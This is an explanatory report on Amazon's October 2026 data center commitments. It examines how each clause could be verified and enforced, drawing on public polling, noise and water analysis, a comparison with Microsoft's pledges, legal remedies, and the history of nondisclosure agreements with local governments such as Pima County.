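# Amazon's Data Center Commitment of October 2026: what it promises and how to tell whether it is kept

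## What Amazon announced on 2 October 2026, and why

The Amazon Data Center Commitment is a four-part statement of how Amazon says it builds and runs its data centers. Amazon published it on 2 October 2026 along with Built Together, a program of more than $1 billion over five years for the US communities that host those data centers. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, presented both in an essay on the company's website, *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* (2026). Garman promised yearly figures on energy and water use, and wrote that Amazon no longer uses nondisclosure agreements with government agencies. He also warned that the United States could lose its lead in artificial intelligence if local governments keep halting data centers.

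### What a data center is, and who approves one

A data center is a building full of computers that people use from a distance. It holds racks of servers, the network links between them, a lot of cooling equipment, and usually backup generators in case the grid fails. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents out such computers. A bank or a streaming service, for example, pays AWS for the storage and computing it uses instead of buying and housing its own machines. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centers worldwide, whether it rents out the computing or uses it for its own services. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

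Small data centers have operated for decades with little public notice. Some of the new ones are much larger than football stadiums and use more energy than small cities, according to ABC News' *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (2026). AI is the main reason. A payroll system or a web shop needs a modest number of ordinary processors, and its owner can spread the work over several sites. Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips working on a single calculation. The chips constantly exchange partial results, so they have to sit close together. Each one draws roughly as much power as a small space heater. A rack of them can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with perhaps ten for a rack of ordinary servers, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that the building must remove. After training, answering users'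 requests takes many more chips of the same kind.

Companies also plan to build most new US data centers in rural areas, while 87% of existing ones are in urban areas, according to a Pew Research Center analysis cited in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). So the host community, meaning the county or town where a data center stands or may stand, is now often a rural county that may never have handled a project of this size.

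That matters because the county usually makes the first real decision, which is about land. Procedures differ from state to state, but usually a developer finds a site near a high-voltage power line and checks the zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build where. If the zoning already allows a data center, county staff check the plans against the code, and the elected board may never vote. If it does not, the developer applies for a rezoning or a special permit. A planning commission then holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected board votes, often attaching conditions on noise, height or distance from houses. The two sides may also sign a community benefits agreement, a contract that lists what the developer will give the community in return. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes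 eight such signed agreements.

The county does not decide some of the most important questions. A state commission generally oversees a private power company's terms for serving a large customer, and an air-quality regulator, usually a state agency, issues the permit for the backup generators. Talks can also begin well before any hearing. WSOC TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026) reports that local leaders in Richmond County, North Carolina, said they had signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon before a data center there was publicly announced in June 2025.

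A government that wants more time can pass a moratorium, which temporarily stops new data centers from being approved or built. New Orleans had done so by mid-July 2026, and New York imposed a statewide moratorium on large data centers that month. Amazon also faces resistance without a moratorium in Loudoun County, Virginia, where officials are objecting to its plan for an 800,000-square-foot project on a former university campus, as Osmonbekov reports in *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (2026).

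### A statement of practice, a spending program and an argument

Anyone who wants to hold Amazon to its word has to pull Garman's post apart, because it contains material of quite different kinds.

The Data Center Commitment is the statement of practice, covering what Amazon pays for electricity, how it deals with local governments, what generators it installs and what figures it will publish. Much of it is in the present tense, so Inside the Suits' *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026), an entry on a website that checks company statements against public documents, treats it as partly a description of what Amazon says it already does and only partly a promise. Amazon addressed it to the public, and no county is a party to it.

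Built Together, the funding part of the commitment, is to pay for community college, training in the skilled trades, and energy-efficiency upgrades to homes, schools and community buildings. Local officials and community groups are to help direct more money to things like roads, parks and fire equipment. In a post about its support for Virginia's community colleges, Amazon calls Built Together its "community investment framework" for the places where it runs data centers.

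The rest of the essay is argument, with claims that may be right or wrong but no promises for Amazon to keep. Garman compares building data centers to building the interstate highways, which the US government began in 1956, except that private companies are paying this time. Garman adds that other countries also want to lead in AI, and that American communities are considering more than 100 moratoriums. Under the heading "Myths vs Facts", Garman disputes common complaints about water and electricity prices.

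Garman's figures can also be right without addressing what residents are complaining about. The first "myth" on his list is that data centers are taking *all* of the country's water, and he replies mostly with national totals and averages. A resident is more likely to worry about one river or one town's wells. Garman's national figures are consistent with the view of Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, who told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers' water use is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive".

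Amazon made these commitments fairly late. AFP's *Amazon makes vow to data center towns* (2026) lists its rivals' moves. In January Microsoft said it would pay the full cost of powering its data centers and stop asking for local tax breaks. OpenAI promised that its Stargate data centers would not raise electricity prices for people living nearby. In March Microsoft gave up nondisclosure agreements with governments. That same month, Amazon and six other companies promised at the White House to supply the electricity for their new data centers themselves and to pay for any grid upgrades they require. Amazon said at the time that it was already paying its full costs without passing them on to others. The October text on electricity therefore largely restates a position Amazon had taken publicly seven months earlier.

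On 30 September, the Senate fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to take up the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to make large data centers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The bill aimed to keep those costs off the bills of other ratepayers, the customers who pay a utility's regulated prices. Garman's post came two days later, which may be a coincidence. Inside the Suits points out that the post does not mention the vote, and found no record of Amazon's position on the bill.

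### What Amazon has at stake

Amazon expects its capital spending to reach $220 billion in 2026. Capital spending is money spent on assets that last for years, here mostly buildings, chips and power equipment. In February Amazon had planned to spend $200 billion, and in 2025 it spent $128 billion. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the estimate in July and repeated it to investors on 29 October, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

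The number covers the whole company, including robots and satellites, not just data centers in American counties, although AI data centers take the largest share. ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026) reports that Jassy attributed the increase from $200 billion to $220 billion mainly to the higher cost of memory chips, so the increase did not mean a tenth more building.

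AWS earns most of Amazon's profit. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had sales of $46.0 billion, 39% more than a year before (Amazon, 2026). It accounted for less than a quarter of Amazon's sales but $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion in operating income. Customers want more capacity than AWS can supply. Jassy told investors in the summer that even $220 billion would not buy enough to meet this year's demand. In *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language report on the October call, 鲍 (2026) puts the backlog of AWS orders at $578 billion and writes that management expects capital spending to rise "significantly" again in 2027.

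Over the twelve months to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in, so its free cash flow was negative. Delays are expensive under those conditions, because if a county halts a project for a year, Amazon may have money tied up in land and equipment there while customers wait for the computing. Built Together is cheap by comparison, since Amazon's capital spending this year reaches $1 billion in less than two days.

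### What Americans think of data centers

News reports of the announcement cited a poll by the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute and AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. They surveyed 3,424 adults between 6 and 24 July 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Ramakrishnan and Sanders report that about 6 in 10, including most Democrats and most Republicans, supported limiting the number of new data centers that companies can build. A majority were "extremely" or "very" concerned about data centers' effects on local electricity prices or water supplies.

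Several pollsters asked whether people oppose a data center in their area, which is a stronger position than supporting a limit. Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026) gives the first results of a question modeled on one that Gallup has long asked about nuclear plants. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) compares two surveys taken four months apart. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports an Economist/YouGov poll from the first half of the year. Osmonbekov reports a Washington Post/Schar School poll of Virginia, one of the two states with the most data centers.

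Two polls have sponsors with an interest in the subject. Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026) reports findings by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs. *Data Center National Polling* (2026) is from ARI, a group that campaigns for rules on AI.

| Date (2026) | Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–18 March | Gallup | A data center in your area | 27% favor, 71% oppose |
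| March | Washington Post/Schar School, Virginians only (Osmonbekov) | Comfortable with a new data center "there" | 35% comfortable |
| By mid-June | Economist/YouGov (RealClearPolling) | A new data center in your community | 24% support, 60% oppose |
| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in your area | 61% oppose, up from 49% in the survey ending in March |
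| Published 13 July | Milltown Partners (Axios) | A data center near your home | 38% support, 34% oppose |
| Published 13 July | Milltown Partners (Axios) | A temporary ban on construction | Nearly half support, 16% oppose |
| 6–24 July | AP-NORC (Ramakrishnan and Sanders) | Limiting the number of new data centers | About 6 in 10 support |
| 17–19 July | Morning Consult for ARI, 2,202 registered voters | A choice between "clear rules" and a halt to all new data centers | 57% rules, 23% halt |

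These figures are hard to compare. In March, Gallup found 71% opposed to a local data center, while Annenberg found 49%. The answer choices may explain some of the gap, since only about 2% of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion. The Virginia figure is also hard to interpret, because Osmonbekov's summary doesn't specify whether "there" meant the state or the respondent's own neighborhood. The ARI question offered a choice between a halt and an option that promised transparency, community input and protection from higher bills. Many people who would accept a moratorium on its own would presumably prefer the second option.

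It is clearer that opposition is growing than how widespread it is. Annenberg's two surveys show it rising by 12 points in four months. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports the same trend in Pew's surveys since January, though many people remain unsure or know little about data centers. Local effects may be only part of the explanation. University of Virginia researchers ran a randomized survey experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* reports their conclusion that people judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but respond to a proposed data center based on their view of the AI industry as a whole. If that is right, a cheaper electricity bill or a free college course will win over some opponents but not others.

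Promises do seem to sway some people, though. Two weeks after Amazon's announcement, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that support for statewide moratoriums softens when companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing the local environmental impact. Amazon's October text contains commitments of this kind. A promise can have this effect as soon as a company makes it, years before anyone knows whether the company has kept it, and a county board may have to vote in the meantime. How could someone outside Amazon tell whether the company is keeping each promise?

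## Which parts of the Commitment can be checked

Amazon says it wants outside scrutiny of its data centers. In September 2026, its sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, promised more openness about their environmental impact (Angelo 2026, *‘Hold us accountable’ on data centers, Amazon sustainability chief says*). How much outsiders can check depends on how each clause of the Commitment is worded.

The Data Center Commitment has four parts, on communities, jobs and economic benefit, community engagement, and building and operating responsibly. Which part a clause belongs to matters less than the answers to four questions:

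- Is it new? A description of existing practice can still be worth having, because Amazon could otherwise quietly drop the practice. But a host community shouldn't count it as a concession.
- Does it have a number or a date? If it has neither, it is hard to show that Amazon has missed it.
- Does Amazon promise a result or only an effort? In Amazon's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a project in Vicksburg, Mississippi, the company writes that it "cannot guarantee specific numbers of local construction jobs" but encourages its contractors to hire locally. Amazon keeps a promise like that by encouraging them, whoever gets the jobs.
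- Who outside Amazon could verify it? A state regulator can inspect a generator without Amazon's permission. A handout by Amazon for a Maryland site mentions reports to the state twice a year and unannounced inspections. For some other clauses, Amazon may hold the only records.

| Clause | New? | Number or date | Result or effort | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's electricity prices cover its energy and grid upgrades | No | None | Result | State utility commission |
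| Built Together funding | The total is new | More than $1 billion over five years | Result, in dollars | Recipients, if they disclose payments |
| Local hiring | No | None | Effort | County, if a contract requires payroll figures |
| No NDAs with government agencies | Yes | In force by 2 October 2026 | Result | Anyone who can request county records |
| Open houses | No | None | Result, though a small one | Anyone |
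| Early sharing of plans | Partly | "Early" has no date | Effort | Officials who know when talks began |
| Tier 4 generators | Apparently, as a general rule | Every new site | Result | Air-quality regulator |
| Sound limits at the site boundary | Probably not | Probably the local legal limit | Result | County, with a sound meter |
| Non-potable water "where possible" | No | None | Effort | Water utility |
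| Yearly energy and water figures | Partly | Yearly, so the first by October 2027 | Result | Anyone can see whether they appear; utilities hold the meter readings |

Several entries in the "New?" column are based on Amazon's earlier statements. The electricity clause restates the company's position from March. By May, Amazon was already using the name Built Together for its community investments. AWS had also pledged yearly water-efficiency figures when it set its 2030 water goal, according to Baxtel's *AWS announces water positive goals for 2030*. The October promise of yearly figures goes further because it includes energy use. Capelouto (2026), in *Amazon launches new data center commitments*, put that promise first among the new commitments.

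Inside the Suits is tracking five of the ten clauses: electricity prices, NDAs, yearly figures, generators and the $1 billion. It plans to use documents such as utility filings and air permits to judge whether Amazon has kept them. It is not tracking open houses, early plans, sound or non-potable water, although neighbors may notice these first.

### Open houses and early plans

Amazon says it holds open houses in the communities where it operates (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash*). It is easy to check whether an open house took place, but that doesn't show what residents can still change by then. Two events in the summer of 2026 differed greatly in how much residents could still change.

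Amazon bought the land for its data center in Gilroy, California, in 2020, began the environmental review in 2022 and broke ground in December 2025, according to Next 10's *Amazon data center rises in Gilroy*. It held an open house on 3 June 2026, which drew protesters. Gilroy Dispatch's *Amazon to host open house on Gilroy data center project* shows that the project already had its approval and permits by then. Environmental reviews in California generally include public notice and a comment period, so the plans were probably available to anyone who knew where to look, but residents still said they had not been kept informed.

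Amazon paused work toward a $5 billion data center in Burbank, Washington, to answer questions, and in early August it filled a high school atrium with booths and staff. *Amazon works to stem data center fears at Burbank open house* (Beaver, 2026) describes the event as full. The Burbank data center was still a proposal at that point, while construction was already visible in Gilroy when people gathered there. Amazon could cite both events as evidence that it keeps its promise.

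The promise to share plans early has the same weakness, since "early" could mean before Amazon buys land, before it applies for a permit or before construction starts. In Richmond County, North Carolina, officials signed NDAs before the project became public, and Amazon later hosted an information session. A reporter can reconstruct the order of events from the deed, the officials' emails and calendars, and the date of the first application. A county could avoid disputes over what counts as early by requiring developers to publish the site plan and the expected power and water demand a set time before the planning commission's hearing, for example 60 days.

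### Sound at the site boundary

The noise clause probably commits Amazon to staying within any legal noise limit at its property line. For a data center in Thane, India, Amazon promises to comply with the country's noise rules and describes mufflers and sound-dampening materials. If the American clause works the same way, it adds little in counties with a good noise ordinance and almost nothing in counties without one.

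A numeric sound limit can still miss the noise that keeps people awake. Ordinances usually set limits in dBA, decibels weighted to match the sensitivity of the human ear. The weighting discounts low tones, by about 15 decibels at 140 hertz. Prince William County's *AWS Data Center Update* (2024), a slide presentation about an AWS site in Virginia, identifies a 140-hertz tone that people feel as well as hear. The slides put the average level at about 54 dBA, with readings from 45 to 69. The slides' scale rates noise of 55 to 60 dBA as disturbing outdoors and audible in most rooms of a house, and a home with noise above 65 as "untenable". The site would therefore meet a 55 dBA limit on the average but exceed the same limit on the highest reading by 14 decibels.

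The slides propose a limit on the combined sustained noise from all nearby data centers and substations, measured at the boundary of the affected property, while Amazon's clause applies at the boundary of its own site. Measuring there is often stricter for a single data center, because the meter is closer to the machines, but it doesn't account for the combined noise of several data centers around one neighborhood. Together, *n* equally loud sources are 10 × log₁₀(*n*) decibels louder than one. If three sites each produce 55 dBA at the same house, the total there is almost 60 dBA, though each company can truthfully report 55.

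Backup generators raise the same problem. When Amazon said it could meet the unusually strict noise limits in Warrenton, Virginia, Protect Fauquier, which opposed its data center there, asked which generators it would install and how many. The group cited a model advertised by its manufacturer at 75 dBA with a full sound enclosure. Ten of those running together would produce about 85 dBA at the distance of the original measurement. Over open ground the level drops by roughly 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so five doublings would bring it down to 55 dBA. Whether that is quiet enough depends on where the nearest bedroom is, and Amazon can't answer the group's question without a generator count and a site plan.

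Distance is easier to check than sound. The AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use* recommends at least half a mile between a data center and any residential property line, which anyone can verify on a map. But half a mile would rule out many sites, including quiet ones. Before the vote, a county could instead ask for a prediction of the noise at the nearest homes, and then for measurements once the building is running. Amazon has prepared material on acoustics before, in *Falls Township Innovation Campus at Keystone Trade Center*, its slides for a public meeting in Pennsylvania.

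### Non-potable water "where possible"

Non-potable water, such as treated wastewater, isn't fit to drink. A data center that cools with it leaves more drinking water for the town. Amazon has done this for years at some sites, and it already described the practice as expanding in an older sustainability document. AWS (2026) writes in its California fact sheet that data centers there use recycled water and return it to the wastewater plant after cooling.

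The word "possible" makes the national clause hard to check. In Mississippi, Amazon promised recycled water at Canton, groundwater on only 30 days a year at Ridgeland, and no water for cooling at Clinton, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Amazon is expanding data centers in central Mississippi, governor announces* (2026). Each promise is a reasonable response to local conditions and is more precise than the national clause. A Ridgeland resident could check the groundwater promise by asking for the pumping records and counting the days.

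Whether reclaimed water is possible at a site also depends on who pays for the infrastructure. In Stafford County, Virginia, AWS is paying to upgrade the wastewater plant and extend a pipeline to its sites, according to AWS's Virginia fact sheet (2026). Before that project, Amazon could have truthfully said that reclaimed water wasn't possible there. The clause doesn't specify how much Amazon should spend to make it possible.

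Amazon's *Water AI Nexus report provides roadmap for water sustainability* mentions a firmer target, a plan to reuse water in 120 locations by 2030. An outsider could count those locations if Amazon names them, but the total wouldn't help a town that isn't among them. In an August statement on data centers in Texas, Amazon (2026) supported reporting how much of its water comes from non-potable or alternative sources. If it published that share for every site, outsiders could judge the clause fairly easily.

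Even then, untreated groundwater may count as non-potable although it comes from the same aquifer as the town's wells. And treated wastewater usually flows back into a river, so any that evaporates in a cooling system is lost to users downstream.

### How Microsoft worded its promises

Microsoft announced its own initiative, Community-First AI Infrastructure, in January 2026. Its five promises cover electricity, water, jobs, local taxes, and community training and nonprofits.

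| Subject | Microsoft, January 2026 | Amazon, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Ask utilities to charge it enough to cover its power and the grid additions it needs | Prices "sufficient to cover" energy and infrastructure improvements |
| Water | Improve water-use intensity by 40% by 2030, replenish more than it withdraws, publish figures for each US data center region | Non-potable water "where possible", yearly figures |
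| Jobs | Train construction workers with unions and technicians through colleges | Local hiring, training through Built Together |
| Local taxes | Not ask for cuts in local property taxes | Not among the promises Inside the Suits tracks |
| Community funding | AI training and support for nonprofits | More than $1 billion over five years |
| NDAs | Not among the five promises; Microsoft gave them up in March | No longer uses them with government agencies |
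| Generators and sound | Not among the five promises | Tier 4 at new sites, sound limits at the boundary |

Microsoft's water promise is easier to check than Amazon's because it sets a percentage and a deadline, with figures at the regional level. Its tax promise is also simple to check, since local officials know whether the company has asked for a tax cut. Amazon is more specific about money and generators.

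The electricity promises show that a result can be harder to verify than an effort. Microsoft promised to ask for a certain kind of rate, and a utility commission's files would show whether it did. Amazon says its payments are high enough, and checking that may take a study of the utility's costs. The two companies' pledges on NDAs now sound similar. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) followed the station's investigation of secrecy agreements in Georgia, and Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026) describes the three companies as pledging to end NDAs or phase them out.

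Neither company's announcement is a contract, however.

### What the law can do with a voluntary statement

A contract generally requires an exchange. Amazon asked for nothing in return for the Commitment, so a resident usually can't sue for breach if the company breaks a promise. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, courts sometimes protect a person who reasonably relied on a definite promise and suffered a loss as a result. A homeowner would struggle to meet that test. A county that dropped a permit condition because of the Commitment might have a slightly stronger case, but a judge would ask why the county hadn't put the promise in the permit.

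Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Most states have similar laws. But most people living next to a data center are not choosing whether to buy from AWS.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed an activist to sue Nike over public statements defending labor conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that a company's factual claims about its own operations can count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, even when they appear in press releases and letters. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million. California voters have since limited private suits of this kind to people who lost money or property.

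Securities law protects investors from false or misleading statements about facts that matter to them, if the company made the statements knowingly or recklessly. This can include statements about safety and the environment. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the mining company Vale over its assurances about dam safety, some of them in sustainability reports, after a dam collapse in Brazil killed 270 people. Vale settled for $55.9 million. Noise from a data center in one county is very unlikely to matter enough to Amazon's shareholders for the law to apply.

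In both fields, the tense of a statement matters a lot. Garman's statement that Amazon no longer uses NDAs with government agencies describes the present, so it was either true or false on the day he published it. The $1 billion is a plan, so if Amazon meant to spend the money and changes its mind in 2028, the original statement wasn't a lie. Much of the Commitment is written in the present tense, which makes it weaker as a promise but gives a regulator stronger grounds to act if the description turns out to be false.

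### What a county gains by writing the promise down

A county can avoid most of these problems by putting the same promise into a document it can enforce. Which documents are available depends on the state and on what the developer still needs from the county.

A zoning condition attaches to the land, so it generally binds whoever owns the data center later. The county can fine a violator or refuse permission to occupy the next building. In Indiana's version, the landowner records written commitments. In a draft for Indianapolis, the developer DC BLOX (2026) promised to keep certain water out of the public sewers, with a rule for emergencies, and to pay "all related costs" of a new substation and of the additional generation and power lines its data center would need. The promise to pay these costs is much closer to an enforceable duty than Amazon's sentence about sufficient prices, although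 the parties could still argue about which costs are "related".

By law, conditions normally have to address the project's effects, and an owner may claim compensation if local rules go too far. Gibson Dunn's *Navigating Data Center Development Risks and Emerging Litigation Trends* (2026) compares how states treat such claims. Virginia follows the federal decisions, while a Texas statute sets the threshold at a 25% loss in property value, but only for a limited range of cases. A noise limit that a well-designed data center can meet is unlikely to come near either threshold. The bigger practical obstacle is that the county may have no vote to attach a condition to if the zoning already allows data centers.

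A development agreement is a negotiated contract in which the county typically promises not to change the rules for the site for some years. Developers value that certainty enough to accept duties that the county couldn't have imposed. In a tax agreement, the county can make each year's tax reduction depend on proof that the company has kept its promises, and can reclaim the money if it hasn't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) warns that if a tax break saves the developer $90 a year for ten years, a community fund has to receive at least $900 before the local government breaks even.

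A community benefits agreement can cover things that have little to do with land use, and residents' groups can sometimes sign it and enforce it themselves. The federation compares ten signed agreements of this kind, most of which go by other names. Eight include duties to build or pay for public improvements. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, the developers agreed to put $10 million each into a foundation and a clean energy fund. The NAACP's template for such agreements also calls for community-led enforcement with authority to halt harmful operations, a power few developers would willingly grant.

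Local officials told the Federation of American Scientists that a community benefits agreement should supplement an ordinance, because an agreement can't fix a gap in the zoning code. Several people the Federation interviewed knew of no data center that had shut down permanently, so the rules for cleaning up an abandoned one appear to be untested.

### From "where possible" to an enforceable clause

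Suppose Amazon plans a data center in a county whose utility can deliver reclaimed water to the site. The national clause would have Amazon use non-potable water "where possible". The county could write this into a development agreement instead (the figures are only illustrative):

> The Owner shall cool the data center only with reclaimed water from the County utility. The Owner may cool with drinking water on no more than 10 days in a calendar year, and only while the utility cannot deliver reclaimed water. The utility shall meter both supplies separately and publish the readings every month. The Owner shall pay the County $50,000 for each day of drinking-water use that breaks these limits. The County may withhold the occupancy permit for any further building until the Owner has paid. These terms bind every later owner of the site.

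"Reclaimed" replaces "non-potable", so Amazon couldn't comply by drilling a well. The ten-day allowance replaces "possible" and depends on whether the utility can deliver, which the utility knows better than Amazon does. The meters are separate because a single total wouldn't show a switch to drinking water. Water utilities and environmental advocates repeatedly told the Federation of American Scientists that they have no standard figures for individual data centers to compare with what developers promised at permitting. Publishing the readings also addresses that complaint.

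The payment is the weakest part. AWS took in about $500 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so paying $50,000 may cost it less than turning off servers on a hot afternoon. The county can't just set a much larger payment, because courts tend to reject a fixed payment that is far out of proportion to the likely harm. Withholding a permit for the next building would probably worry Amazon more, but the county can't do that once the last building is finished. After that, it could withhold a yearly tax reduction that depends on the meter readings.

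Officials may have trouble finding out what other places obtained. The federation had to use public-records requests to get nine of its ten agreements, and it names confidentiality agreements as one reason signed examples are hard to find.

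## The end of nondisclosure agreements with local governments

Garman's essay says in a single sentence that Amazon no longer uses nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) "with government agencies we work with on our projects", as quoted by WSOC TV. An NDA is a contract that forbids a party, here usually a county, a city or an individual official, to reveal stated information. How much the promise changes depends on what those agreements did and how many other ways there are to keep a project quiet.

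### How companies keep a site search secret

A company looking for land usually starts by giving the project a code name. Officials use the name in emails and on meeting agendas, so a resident who searches the county's records for "Amazon" finds nothing. Code names in Louisiana have included "Project Gondor" and "Project Fast and Furious", according to Type Investigations (2026), a nonprofit newsroom.

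The company may also have someone else sign the documents. Sometimes the signer is a shell company, which exists mainly on paper and puts its own name on deeds and applications. The Texas Tribune reports that tech giants use shell companies to hide their identity in public filings. The signer can also be a consultant who approaches counties for an unnamed client, or a developer who plans to build the data center and lease it to a tenant.

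Officials usually sign an NDA before they learn anything of substance about a project. In Louisiana, they may have to sign two. The state's economic development agency has a standard agreement that bars signers from revealing anything about the project, even the company's name. For larger projects, the company often has its own agreement. Meta, for instance, required everyone in the talks about its Hyperion data center to sign one.

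Negotiations over land, power, water and taxes follow, and sometimes last more than a year. The public hears about the project when the developer needs a vote or the governor is ready to announce it. In November 2025, Abigail Whittington heard that a data center might be coming to Shreveport, Louisiana, and asked the mayor and several state legislators about it. All of them had signed NDAs, and none answered her. On 23 February 2026, the governor announced that Amazon would build a $12 billion data center with several campuses in the area.

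Danny McCormick, a state representative from the same parish, didn't know about the project either, and nobody had asked him to sign an NDA. So these agreements can keep information from other officials as well as residents, and those officials may still have to vote on the project, as Garofalo (2025) points out in *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals*. Garofalo works for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration.

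### What Pima County agreed to

The terms of one of Amazon's nondisclosure agreements are public. Pima County, Arizona, signed it on 1 March 2023 for Project Blue, a plan to build up to ten data centers on 290 acres of county land near Tucson. Arizona Luminaria (2025), a local news site, obtained the agreement through a records request.

The agreement covers "all nonpublic information relating to the company involved", as the Arizona Daily Star quotes it, and anything else the county should reasonably treat as confidential. It also covers the existence of the talks, so an employee who told a resident that the county was talking to Amazon, even without giving details, would have broken the agreement unless Amazon had consented.

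The county also promised not to tell even its own personnel who the end user was unless the law required it. Its procurement director signed the agreement, and the elected Board of Supervisors seems never to have learned officially who the end user was. After the supervisors voted 3–2 in June 2025 to sell the land for Project Blue, one of them, Rex Scott, told the Arizona Daily Star that the board had never received any communication naming the end user.

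These duties last for five years or until the project is complete, whichever comes first. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) links to a copy of the agreement with an end date of 1 March 2028 in its file name. So the agreement is apparently still in force, unless Amazon or the county has ended it.

There is an exception for public-records law, which is more or less required because a county generally can't sign away duties that the state imposes on it. If someone requests a confidential document, the county may release what the law requires, but it must first give Amazon ten days' notice so that the company can ask a court to block the release. In a column for Arizona Builder's Exchange, Murphy describes a records request that went through the same procedure. The county replied that it was notifying the developer, which then had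 ten days to provide a court order.

The exception works, since it is how the agreement became public. But it only helps people who suspect there is something to ask for. It also covers only requests for records, so an official who knew the answer to a question at a public meeting still couldn't give it.

In June 2024 the county also signed an NDA with IPI Management LLC, a Delaware company acting for other financial backers of Project Blue. That agreement covers many kinds of information, including formulas, source code, costs and real-estate data. Even if Amazon had released the county from its NDA, the county would still have had to keep IPI's information confidential.

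Amazon's involvement became public in the summer of 2025, when the county administrator mistakenly released a 2023 memo that identified AWS as the likely operator. On 6 August the Tucson City Council unanimously rejected annexation, which would have given the site city water. The Star reports that the secrecy contributed to that vote. In September the county supervisors voted 4–1 to require disclosure of all details, including the end user, 90 days before any vote on a project. The majority included two supporters and two opponents of Project Blue. One of the supporters, Matt Heinz, said of the agreement with Amazon that "it can't happen again".

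### How common the agreements are

Noël writes in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, a brief for the consumer group Public Citizen, that 80% of Virginia localities with proposed or existing data centers have NDAs in place. Campaigners cite this figure more often than any other.

The sociologist Eric Bonds and the student Viktor Newby used the Freedom of Information Act to request any nondisclosure agreements with data center companies from each Virginia locality that had a data center or a proposal for one. According to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*, 25 of the 31 localities had at least one.

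The university's figure of 25 out of 31 counts localities, although Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes them as projects. A county with ten data centers and one NDA therefore counts the same as a county with an NDA for every project. The figure also covers all data center companies, so it doesn't show how often Amazon used NDAs.

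Garofalo thinks 25 is probably an undercount, because records laws and other restrictions often block the release of the agreements. FXBG Advance reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that King George County was "largely unresponsive" at an early stage of the research.

Counts from other states are rougher. In Wisconsin, NDAs covered four of seven major projects, according to a Wisconsin Watch tally cited in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) found at least eight data center NDAs in Pennsylvania through records requests. Reporters in Louisiana found that elected officials had signed at least 54 NDAs since early 2024, but many had nothing to do with data centers.

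In Orange County, Virginia, ten local officials signed NDAs for Amazon's benefit. Novaknown reports that the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, obtained the agreements only by suing the county for its records.

In Georgia, WSB-TV obtained a development agreement with the Douglasville-Douglas County Water and Sewer Authority, a public utility, in which even the company's name was redacted. A Google agreement with the same authority had page after page of redactions. The station also found an NDA involving Microsoft. Because development agreements are separate from NDAs, they could still be heavily redacted even if tech companies stopped signing NDAs.

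### Are the companies' reasons any good?

One reason for secrecy is that landowners will probably ask for more if they learn that Amazon is the buyer. This is a real concern while a company is still assembling a site, but it mostly disappears once the company has a contract or an option on the land. In Pima County, a lower price was worse for the public, because the county was the seller and any extra money would have gone to its taxpayers.

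NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reports that companies also want to hide their strategies from competitors until they announce a project, and that NDAs are common in other kinds of development deals. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, says a company scouting several states doesn't want one of them to know what another is offering.

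Keeping bids secret helps the company much more than it helps the states, because a state may gain from hiding its own bid but loses by not seeing the others. Garofalo told Type Investigations that the template for these agreements was Amazon's 2018 contest for its second headquarters, when the company required every competing city and state to sign an NDA. Garofalo thinks the offers reached billions of dollars because no government knew what the others were offering.

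Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer Applied Digital, told NPR that he uses NDAs mainly because of securities law, according to the report on Michigan Public's site. A new campus can move a public company's share price, and officials who don't know the rules might trade on the news. That could well apply to Cummins's company, which is building a $3.6 billion campus in Louisiana. The argument is less convincing for Amazon, because the $12 billion Shreveport project is only about 5% of its expected capital spending for 2026, and Amazon will presumably spread the cost over several years. Announcing the project would also remove the risk of officials trading on private news. Cummins said he would love to get away from NDAs, because secrecy "just feels sneaky to people".

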